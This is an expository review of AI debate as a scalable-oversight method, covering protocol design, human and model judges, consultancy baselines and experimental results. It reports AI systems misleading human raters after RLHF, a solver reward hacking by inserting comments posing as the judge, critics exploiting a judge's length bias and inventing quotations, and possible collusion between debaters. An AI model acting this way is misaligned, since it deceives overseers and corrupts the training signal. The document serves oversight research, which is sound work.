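# AI debate with a human judge: protocol design, evidence and use in decisions

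## What AI debate asks of a human judge

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems. Two systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge follows the argument and picks one of the answers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* and intended the judge to be a person. Many later experiments replace the person with an AI model, called a model judge, because it is cheaper and quicker. A human judge brings difficulties that a model judge does not, and most of them follow from the job that the 2018 proposal gives the judge.

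### Answers that people cannot check

Much of the supervision of AI systems consists of people looking at an output and saying whether it is good. Often that is enough. Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip, where a person who could never steer the robot through the movement can still see whether it worked. Other outputs are harder to judge because a wrong answer can look right. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) lists some ordinary cases. Confirming the solution to a graduate-level physics problem takes expertise, evaluating a literature review takes a lot of time, and finding a race condition in computer code (a fault that appears only when two operations happen in the wrong order) takes careful reasoning.

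This matters because of how developers train AI assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs. Developers use these ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would rate an output. They then adjust the first model so that its outputs earn higher predicted ratings. This process favours true outputs only to the extent that raters can recognise them. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training produces a model that sounds truthful, whether or not it is.

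In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to check a model's answers to reading questions and programming tasks. RLHF increased the rate at which people approved wrong answers by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming tasks, without making the model better at either. People with more time would presumably have caught more of the wrong answers.

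Debate is one method of scalable oversight, which lets people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot check unaided, usually with help from AI. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim of scalable oversight as an accurate training signal, meaning a verdict that developers can use as reward, even for systems that exceed human experts.

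### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues start from a simple remedy. If a person cannot find the flaw in an answer, a second AI system could point it out. But the alleged flaw may be spurious, and a person may be unable to tell that either, so somebody has to be able to answer the criticism, and somebody has to be able to answer the reply. A debate lets this run on until what remains in dispute is small enough for a person to decide. In its simplest form it goes as follows:

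1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum game), so each debater's reward depends only on winning.

The judge works from an instruction in ordinary language, and Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. The debaters improve through self-play, in which copies of one model argue against each other many times and the verdicts serve as reward. After training, a user can take the system's answer without a debate, which is a different use of the method from holding a debate to reach a decision.

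In this original version, the debaters choose their own answers, which may be the same, so neither has to lie. Irving and colleagues hoped that training would settle at a point where both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can, because neither could do better by changing strategy. Experimenters, however, usually assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, since matching an honest debater with a determined liar is the quickest way to test whether honesty wins.

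"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a person who wants to know where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska. The other, Bob, answers Bali, and the judge leans his way because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that Bali is out of the question because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, which puts Alaska ahead. Bob answers that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Choosing the best destination from scratch would have meant comparing every possible place on weather, cost and much else. After these four statements, the judge only has to decide whether two weeks is soon enough, which can be checked on a calendar. If the flight leaves in ten days, Alice can point that out and win.

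The debaters left out many relevant points, such as Bali's nicer beaches and Alaska's pleasant summers. Each statement replies to the one before it, so the debate follows only one of many possible lines of argument, and the judge has to trust that a strong opponent would have raised anything more damaging. If Alice had used her second turn to switch from Alaska to Hawaii, she should lose, even if Hawaii is the best choice, because her first answer had already lost to Bali. An analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, supports the hope that short debates can settle very large questions.

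The judge has to follow rules that do not come naturally. Deciding as soon as the answer seems obvious is a mistake. In the example of Bali and Alaska, Bali looked right after two statements, but Alaska did after three. A debater should also lose if one of their points is refuted, even if they made another, more moving point that nobody answered. Competitive debating trains people in nearly the opposite habit, since a speaker is penalized for every argument left unanswered, and Irving and colleagues expected that judges might need explicit instruction on this. They also wanted judges to reward a debater who admits that a question cannot be settled and successfully defends that admission. The judge has to apply this last rule carefully, because debate stops producing answers if pleading ignorance wins too easily.

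### Is it easier to refute a lie than to tell one?

The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that lying convincingly in a debate is harder than refuting the lie. If this holds, a debater does best by being honest, but otherwise the same training rewards the better liar. They regard the claim as an empirical one that needs testing in each setting.

The argument for the assumption is that a liar has to stay consistent with everything the opponent might bring up, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. Irving and colleagues illustrated this with an informal game in which people played all the roles. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see, and each player may reveal a single pixel. Alice truthfully says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, says it is a blade of grass.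 Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to lie again to defend his first lie, and the exchange continues until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. Irving and colleagues report that lying was extremely difficult once the players knew the game, but they did not test this formally.

A photograph is an easy case, though, because a pixel settles the matter and the judge has no prior opinion about whether the animal is a cat. On most questions, refuting a lie takes work from both the opposing debater, who has to find the flaw, and the judge, who has to recognise it as a flaw and give it more weight than the liar's fluent reply. If the judge fails to do this, the opposing debater's skill makes no difference.

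Other researchers recognised early on that the assumption that truth has an advantage in debate is about people as well as machines. Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, asked whether it holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that only experiments on people could resolve such uncertainties. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) ran one with 369 participants, reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, and found that slanted rhetoric moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. Honest debaters can use the same rhetoric, so this does not mean that liars win, but truth's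 advantage has to be large enough to outweigh the effect of rhetoric.

### What to compare debate with

How often judges reach the right answer after a debate is not enough to show that the debate helped, because they might have done as well without it or with one AI system instead of two. Experimenters therefore run the same questions under other arrangements for comparison.

The simplest baseline is direct answering, in which the judge answers without any AI argument. Comparing debate with it shows whether the arguments help. How hard it is to beat depends on the experiment. Many studies create an information gap, where the debaters can read a source that the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues used long science-fiction stories, and in 91% of their debates the judge began by giving each of the two answers a probability between 45% and 55%, which is close to guessing. Almost any relevant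 quotation from the story should improve on that. Direct answering is much harder to beat when the judge has the same information as the debaters but reasons less well. In that situation, Kenton and colleagues found that debate gave model judges a small advantage or none.

Comparing debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced, shows what an opponent adds. In consultancy, a single AI system, the consultant, argues unopposed for an answer that the experimenters assign, which is right half of the time. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge had as much argument to read per round as in a debate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran consultancy for both the correct and the incorrect answer, so that the starting odds were 50/50, as in debate. In the experiment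 by Michael and colleagues, where skilled people stood in for future AI systems, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person faces an expert who may be arguing for a falsehood and nobody contradicts the expert. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time. Real assistants are wrong less often, so Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline. They also tested open consultancy, in which the AI system argues for the answer it prefers. On questions about an article hidden from the judge, their consultant preferred the right answer 88% of the time. A judge who always agreed with it would have scored 88% in open consultancy and 50% when the consultant was assigned an answer.

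Open consultancy, in which the AI consultant chooses which answer to argue for, tests whether a debate serves the judge better than hearing out an AI system that is usually right. It also shows what happens when that system is wrong. Kenton and colleagues found that their model judges were about as easily convinced when the consultant had chosen a wrong answer as when it had chosen a right one. When an opponent challenged the wrong choice, the judges caught many more of these errors, but they also rejected some correct answers. These results don't show whether people would do the same, and Kenton and colleagues name people's ability to follow and judge the arguments of far more capable systems as a key uncertainty.

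### What gradient descent cannot do to a person

The formal experiment in the 2018 paper did not test people either. Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Two programs saw an image, each claimed it showed a particular digit, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time to a judge that saw nothing else. Given six pixels picked at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters picked the six pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar had nine false digits to try and needed only one to work. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Much of the gain came from making the liar commit to a digit at the start. Without that commitment, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and the honest debater's rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

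The judge in this experiment was a classifier, a small neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained beforehand to read digits from scattered pixels. Gradient descent sets the numerical weights that determine such a network's behaviour. After each batch of examples, it computes which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, and moves the weight slightly that way. The six-pixel judge was trained on 30,000 batches of 128 samples, or 3.84 million samples. Liu and colleagues allowed a participant fifteen minutes for a session with one main debate. At that pace, one person would need about 480 working years to get through 3.84 million debates, and nobody could directly adjust whatever in that person's thinking caused each error, as gradient descent adjusts weights.

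Researchers can correct a model that agrees too readily when judging written debates by training it further. Arnesen and colleagues noticed that the language model GPT-4-Turbo sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right in only half of the cases. They trained it on human verdicts from earlier experiments, which made it more accurate and improved its calibration, the match between its stated confidence and how often it was right. Researchers can't adjust a human judge who agrees too readily in this way.

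Experimenters can choose human judges, teach them, pay them and give them tools. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team. They told the judges the correct answer after every debate and ranked them on a leaderboard whose scoring rule rewarded honest reports of how confident they were. The judge's screen showed the debaters' quotations in the order they appeared in the story. Liu and colleagues paid judges a flat $4.50, plus $0.50 for a correct verdict. These measures affect a judge's behaviour as a whole, and only roughly. Feedback also requires questions with known answers, but debate is meant for questions that nobody knows the answer to.

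Gradient descent can adjust the debaters over many thousands of debates, with the verdict as their reward. If judges tend to favour the longer statement, training will produce longer statements, whichever side is right. The judges' habits stay much as they were while the debaters adapt to them, so the results depend heavily on the rules of the debate and on who judges it.

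## Three uses of a human verdict

Developers can use a human judge's verdict on who won a debate in three ways. They can reward the debaters based on it, add it to a model judge's training data, or act on it directly. A judge who is reliable enough for one use may be far too unreliable for another, because a wrong verdict has different consequences in each.

### Reward, example or decision

When the verdict serves as reward, training optimises each debater to win under the human judge and leaves the judge unchanged. Developers hope this produces a system whose opening answer they can trust without a debate. Irving and colleagues also hoped that the debaters would be about as capable as systems trained without any safety measures. However, honesty may not last through training, because debaters that have become honest may forget how to deal with a liar and then lose to the next one they face.

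When human verdicts serve as examples, developers first train a model judge to predict them, then train the debaters to win under that judge. Irving and colleagues proposed this because human time is expensive. They argued that the model judge could be less capable than the debaters, since judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, and that it would therefore need less training data. Developers can check the model judge by comparing its verdict with a person's on the same debate. The hope is still for honest answers, but this now also requires the model judge to agree with people about the debates that trained debaters produce, which may be quite different from the debates it learned from.

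A person can use the verdict directly to make a decision, by reading a debate about their question and acting on the result. Nothing is optimised against the verdict in this case. The debate is only meant to make the person more likely to get that question right than they would be without it. It doesn't matter if one debater lies throughout, as long as the judge notices.

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, make a similar distinction for scalable oversight as a whole. A method may replace or extend human feedback in training, with the aim of making honesty the model's best policy, or it may be applied when the model is used, to catch false statements. They argue that judge accuracy, the usual measure in debate experiments, can be a misleading guide to how well a method would work in training. Their example amounts to open consultancy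 with a judge who always agrees. On a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so such a judge would appear very accurate. But the judge's verdicts would be worthless as a training signal, because a false answer would have earned the same reward.

Sudhir and colleagues therefore measure how much better an AI system scores by arguing for the true answer than by arguing for the false one. Suppose the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after the system argues for it, and gives the false answer 0.6 after the system argues for that instead. The difference in score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to one, since they come from separate conversations. In a debate where two copies of one model speak simultaneously, however, the judge hears both cases in the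 same conversation, and the measure depends only on the judge's accuracy. The same percentage then describes both how strongly honesty is rewarded and how reliable the decision is, although its consequences for the two are very different.

### Which mistakes average out

If a judge is right 60% of the time on every kind of question, and debaters score 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, a debater averages 0.6 when arguing for the true answer and 0.4 when arguing for the false one. A single verdict may reward the debater arguing for the false answer, but the chance that the false side wins more often than the true side is less than 2% over 100 debates and negligible over 1,000. Training combines a great many verdicts, so on balance it pushes the debaters towards the truth.

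The same judge is a poor decision-maker. Out of 1,000 decisions, about 400 will be wrong, and the 600 correct ones don't help the people who received wrong answers.

Now suppose that this judge is right only 40% of the time on one kind of question, which makes up a tenth of all questions. The judge's overall accuracy drops from 60% to 58%, which an experimenter could easily overlook. A debater that always argues for the truth wins 58% of its debates, while one that argues for the falsehood on this kind of question and for the truth on the rest wins 60%. Training favours the second debater, and collecting more verdicts makes this outcome more certain.

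| Judge's accuracy on a kind of question | Average reward for arguing truthfully | Average reward for arguing falsely | Answers that training favours | Wrong decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 | True | 40 |
| 40% | 0.4 | 0.6 | False | 60 |

If training worked perfectly, the system would answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, while the judge would decide only 58 correctly. But the system would be wrong on every question of the kind the judge is weak on, and a user who takes its answers without a debate would have no opposing argument to help them notice the errors.

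These sums assume that the debaters know the true answer, that they can tell which kind of question they are facing, and that the judge's accuracy stays the same while they improve. Real training can break any of these assumptions. The digit experiment in the 2018 paper still shows how debaters find a judge's weak spots. The judge's errors were spread fairly widely over the ten digits when it saw random pixels, but the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9 when the debaters picked the pixels. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect the cause was a rule that debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the written digit. An honest debater therefore could not point to an empty spot where an 8 would have had ink.

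### What 100,000 verdicts cost

Human verdicts are slow to collect. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 in sessions that averaged about 11 minutes. At that pace, 100,000 verdicts would take about 18,300 hours, or roughly nine years of full-time work for one person. At the flat $4.50 that Liu and colleagues paid their judges, those verdicts would cost $450,000 before bonuses.

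A large AI company could afford that. The delay is the bigger problem, because each update changes the debaters, and the next update needs verdicts on new debates. Even small training runs need many verdicts. Arnesen and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on preference pairs, each made up of two alternative speeches for the same side. Every three pairs required four finished debates, or about 20,000 verdicts over the two rounds of training. Human judges would have needed almost 3,700 hours to supply them.

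Longer tasks make this worse. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about an experiment at Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), which they think makes fast human judgements hopelessly impractical. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a model's verdicts as reward, and they expect developers to train each generation of AI systems on the previous generation's verdicts. People would design the debate rules, audit the results and revise the protocol, but they would not judge the debates. The model judge need not have been trained on any human verdicts on debates.

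### Training debaters against a model judge

Arnesen and colleagues used human verdicts indirectly, through their retrained GPT-4-Turbo judge. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, and argued about short stories that the judge could not read. They first learned to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, then learned from the judge's confidence in their side at the end of each debate.

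Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of the same model from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy on 433 held-out questions rose by 4 percentage points, although the debaters were not rewarded for it. A consultant trained to persuade the same judge unopposed produced no such gain. After training, the debaters also quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultant quoted less and mostly repeated itself.

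Refutation contributed little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right in 77% of debates, averaged over all stages of training, and 75% of the time when it read two consultants who never saw each other's arguments. It was as accurate after one round of speeches, in which neither side could reply, as after two. Most of the benefit seems to have come from seeing the evidence for both answers, whereas the 2018 proposal relies on each debater exposing the other's lies. The experimenters also assigned the sides, so the debaters practised defending false answers as often as true ones. The experiment therefore shows that better debaters can make a judge more accurate, but not that training makes a debater honest.

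Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in the paper behind the Google DeepMind post, let the answer itself change during training. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both Alice, who wrote a solution to a competition mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticised it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The judge stayed the same throughout, and the experimenters used the correct answers in this run only to measure the results. For comparison, they trained Alice without Bob on the same judge's votes and, in a separate run, on the correct answers.

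Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without Bob, 74.7% with Bob and 77.3% when the correct answers served as reward, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, and the comparison rests on three runs without Bob, four with Bob and one with the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues give more weight to what happened after the peak. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward without doing the task well. With Bob, her accuracy held steady. This matters when nobody knows the correct answers, because developers then cannot tell when to stop training.

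In the runs without Bob, Alice used crude tricks, such as inserting comments written as if they came from the judge or from Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained these comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all of them did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice did not develop these habits when Bob was her opponent, though she still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

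The experimenters weakened the judge further by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. Adding Bob then helped, and letting Alice reply to him helped more. With that extra reply, Alice became almost as accurate as she had been in debates with the stronger judge. The arguments themselves were poor. Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the question, and Alice replied in capital letters.

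### When the critic exploits the judge

Unlike a debater who is free to pick the true answer, Bob gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects Alice's solution, even if it is correct. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, which he did often early in training but rarely by the end. Without a limit on the length of his criticism, he wrote more and more, and soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long answers. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but risked leaving Bob too little room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

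They compare their results with those of a concurrent experiment that also used mathematics problems and a weaker model as judge. The solver there could do most of the problems before training, and they think this is why the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The solver's accuracy rose during training, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the exploitation of the judge got worse.

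A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, because the solver learns from the difference between the rewards for correct and incorrect solutions. For example, a critic might make the judge so suspicious that it accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones. A correct solution still earns four times as much reward on average as an incorrect one, so the solver has an incentive to get the answer right. But anyone who used this judge to make decisions would reject four out of five correct answers. If the critic wins every time, the difference in rewards disappears and the solver has nothing left to learn from.

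Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as forcefully as possible even if the client is guilty. They accept that Bob may lie, since developers keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. This makes sense in training, but a person who reads the debate to make a decision learns little from an objection that Bob would have raised whether or not Alice was right.

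In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether debate could improve labels that could be used to train a model. They used code and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Most of the improvement came from the critic's opening position, and later rebuttals made no difference. The researchers warn against assuming that the result carries over to questions whose answers are harder to verify.

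### What these experiments leave open about people

No person judged the trained debaters in either of the two main experiments. Arnesen and colleagues had human verdicts only on debates by people and by other models. They also tested their debaters with a second judge, GPT-4o, which had not been trained for the task. The debaters that did well with the first judge also did well with the second (a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants). This suggests that the debaters had learned more than how to appeal to the quirks of one judge. Since both judges were OpenAI models, the result doesn't show that the same arguments would persuade people or help them find the truth.

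Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and debaters had similar architectures and training data. The gap between a person and a far more capable AI system may cause different kinds of failure. Few people would mistake a comment in Alice's solution for their own opinion. But people may have weaknesses that a model judge lacks, and training against a model would not have rewarded debaters for finding them. The right word limit for people is just as uncertain, because a length that keeps Bob from overwhelming Flash Lite could be too long for a tired person or too short for an expert.

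Another reason for caution is that a protocol that works badly with a model judge may work well with people, and vice versa. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that debates between untrained models raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the effect on model judges ranged from a gain to a loss.

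It is also unclear how easily debaters can learn to convince a judge of what they know. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to reward Bob, who learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. Bob progressed slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from, or that the judge was too reluctant to change its mind. People can also be inconsistent and reluctant to change their minds, but nobody has yet trained a debater on enough human verdicts to measure how much this slows learning.

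Developers could also combine the uses by training debaters first and then holding occasional debates after deployment. Brown-Cohen and Kenton recommend this order for catching bad behaviour, because two systems that have not learned to compete might cooperate to fool the judge. If a person is to judge these later debates, though, the critic's arguments have to be useful to that person, and the critics trained so far seldom admit that an answer is correct.

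## What the judge sees: turns, length, quotations and questions

A human judge learns about the question mostly from the debate transcript, so the rules that shape the transcript determine what the judge can find out. The designer decides who speaks when, how much each debater may write, how many rounds there are and who ends them. The designer also decides what evidence the debaters can show, whether the judge may ask questions, and whether the debaters choose their own sides. Most of these rules are meant to prevent the verdict from being decided by something other than the truth, such as a clever last word.

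### Turns and the last word

In a sequential debate, the debaters alternate, as Alice and Bob did over Alaska and Bali. The second speaker can respond to what the first has just said, and nobody can respond to the final statement. In a simultaneous debate, both debaters write their statements for a round without seeing each other's, and can reply only in the next round. Neither debater speaks last, but both can make claims in the final round that the other cannot answer.

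Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) compared the two formats in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. Four AI models debated 145 questions without a right answer, mostly moral dilemmas, and a less capable model judged them. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker in the sequential debates won far more often than chance would explain. The exception paired the strongest debater, OpenAI's o3, with the weakest, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and there the difference in skill may have mattered more than the order. Since the judge was a model, the result doesn't show how strongly speaking last affects human judges.

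Michael and colleagues had debaters write opening statements simultaneously and then take turns. The judge saw a round's statements only when both were finished, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write and the delay could have revealed who was lying.

Judges may also favour an answer because of its position on the page. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues showed each debate to their model judges twice, swapping the debaters' positions the second time. A person who has read a debate once cannot judge it afresh, so for human judges they randomised the positions instead. People showed little preference for either position when they had a debate to read, and more when they had to guess. Swapping works only for simultaneous debates, since a reply makes no sense before the statement it answers.

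Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, suggest checking a debate by reversing the speaking order. The truth does not depend on who speaks last, so if the debaters' rewards change a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to it. Designers can run this check even on questions whose answers they don't know.

### How long a debate should run

Word limits are meant to stop a debater from winning by writing more, and there is some evidence that judges need this protection. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, found that judges became about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words arguing for it. Arguments for right answers were no longer than those for wrong ones, so a longer argument was not a sign that its answer was right.

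Khan and colleagues allowed each debater 150 words per round and a consultant 300, so three rounds of debate or consultancy came to at most 900 words. Before the main experiment, they ran trials with different word limits, models and prompts. One trial compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350. Human judges who read debates without intervening were between 86% and 92% accurate across these trials, so the exact limit may matter less than applying the same one to both sides.

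A fixed number of rounds creates another problem. A debater who knows that no reply is coming can risk a bolder lie. Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop, so that the debaters always had to expect another reply. To keep judges from prolonging the debate until they had seen most of the evidence, they charged for each extra round. The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who gave the correct answer 80% after continuing twice scored −0.32 − 0.10 = −0.42. Somebody who stopped at the start and gave each answer 50% scored −1.

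The judges sometimes ended debates too early. In 25% of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after a single round, before either debater could rebut the other. In another 8%, they had changed their minds and stopped immediately, so neither debater could respond to their new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round in both situations.

Khan and colleagues fixed the length at three rounds, partly to prevent such early endings. Three rounds leave room for a claim, a criticism and a defence. In a survey of 16 of their judges, none said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful.

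### Why a short debate can mislead a careful judge

A debate can also end too early even if the judge makes no obvious mistake. Kovařík and Carey show this with a simple mathematical model in which the world is a list of facts and the answer to a question depends on some of them. The debaters take turns revealing one fact each and cannot lie. The judge knows how probable each fact was beforehand and updates correctly on what the debaters reveal, but does not consider why they chose to reveal it.

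Suppose a machine has ten parts, each of which works with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The judge must decide whether all ten work, and in fact they do. Before the debate, the judge gives this a probability of 1/1,024. In each of three rounds, the honest debater reveals that one part works, and the opponent reveals an irrelevant fact, such as the machine's colour. The judge still doesn't know whether the other seven work, so the probability that all ten do is now (1/2)⁷ = 1/128, or about 0.8%. Although both debaters made only true statements, the judge is more than 99% confident in the wrong answer.

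With ten rounds, the honest debater could have revealed every part. Kovařík and Carey prove that a debate of N rounds leads to the right answer whenever the question depends on at most N facts, because either debater can reveal all of them without the other's help. If the question depends on even one more fact, the debate can end with the worst possible answer.

A shrewder judge would notice that the opponent never named a broken part. An opponent who knew of one would have won by revealing it, so silence suggests that there is none. Irving and colleagues rely on this kind of inference when they ask the judge to trust that a strong opponent would have raised anything more damaging. But the inference is only strong if the opponent is very reliable. If opponents find no broken part in 1% of the debates where there is one, the judge should still put the chance that all ten parts work at only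 about 9%. The three working parts hardly help, since a dishonest debater would also have picked working ones to show.

These starting odds are unusually harsh, but the mechanism does not depend on them. A false claim may hold up if just one fact is missing, while the true answer takes many facts to establish. Kovařík and Carey also describe a form of stalling, in which the dishonest debater raises an unlikely problem that the honest one can resolve only by revealing an equally unlikely solution. The honest debater may need several turns to answer one objection, and if the debate ends first, the objection stands.

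On other questions, the verdict can keep changing until the end of the debate. If the question is whether the number of working parts is odd or even, each newly revealed working part reverses the answer. A judge who expects nearly all the remaining parts to be broken will be confident in the new answer each time, then switch when the next working part is revealed.

Real debaters can make a general claim, such as "all ten parts work", and challenge the opponent to name an exception, but the model leaves this out. Kovařík and Carey consider such claims critical to the success of debate, because they save time and commit a debater to a position that the opponent can attack. They help only if the judge counts a failure to answer against the opponent.

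### Quotations and questions

If only the debaters can read a document, a dishonest debater can make up what it contains. Michael and colleagues therefore let debaters insert certified quotations, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were word for word. A statement could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations. Khan and colleagues used a program to compare every quotation with the source and mark exact matches as verified, and they told judges to trust only those. They warn that their results apply only where debaters can provide checked evidence of this kind.

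The software checks only the wording of quotations. A debater can quote accurately but leave out the sentence that changes the meaning, and the opponent then has to find it. The honest side's most common failure was choosing poor quotations, which Khan and colleagues found at least partly responsible for 67% of the wrong judgments people made. Often the story contained a passage that would have settled the matter. In 26% of the wrongly judged debates, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

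Judges are allowed to ask questions so that the debaters will address whatever the judge is unsure about. Khan and colleagues compared static debates, in which human judges read a finished transcript, with interactive ones, in which they could comment or ask questions after each round. Accuracy was the same in both. This may be because the opposing debater already raises many of the objections a judge would think of.

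In consultancy, the judge has no opposing debater and must rely on questions, which are a poor substitute. In 74% of the consultancies that people judged wrongly, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. If a consultant offers no evidence against its own answer, the judge can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it.

### Two experiments in which debate did not help

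Most of the evidence about people judging debates under these rules comes from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Many of the texts are science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The questions are hard to answer in a hurry but clear enough to someone who has read the whole story, so researchers can give debaters an advantage over the judge and still know the right answer.

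In the single-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, 14 experienced writers read the stories and argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three passages from the story. The arguments for the two answers were written independently, so neither responded to the other. Then 194 people recruited online had 90 seconds per question to pick an answer. Over three rounds, they alternated between seeing only the story, the story with the selected passages, and the story with both the passages and the arguments. Nobody judged the same question under more than one condition.

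The passages improved judges' accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. Parrish and colleagues broke down the results by how they had selected each question's wrong answer. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On those questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the passages and 71.7% with the arguments as well. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the 91 respondents said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them, but they were about as accurate as those who used them.

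Since neither writer had answered the other's argument, the researchers suspected that judges needed to see rebuttals. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports a second experiment that added them. One question was about an alien ship's main aim. The right answer was to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer was to deliver them to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that wanting captives unharmed was typical of bounty hunters. A second writer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

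This time, 16 judges, chosen for their accuracy in a pilot, had up to five minutes per judgement and could abstain. With the story and selected passages, they were right on 74.8% of questions, wrong on 17.5% and abstained on the rest. With arguments and rebuttals added, they were right on 72.2% and wrong on 20.7%. When the researchers rewarded abstaining more strongly, the judges were wrong on about 13% of questions with or without the arguments and rebuttals. None of the differences in accuracy between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant, so the experiment gives little reason to think the arguments did harm and no sign that rebuttals helped.

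### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge. Judges reached the correct verdict in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0.

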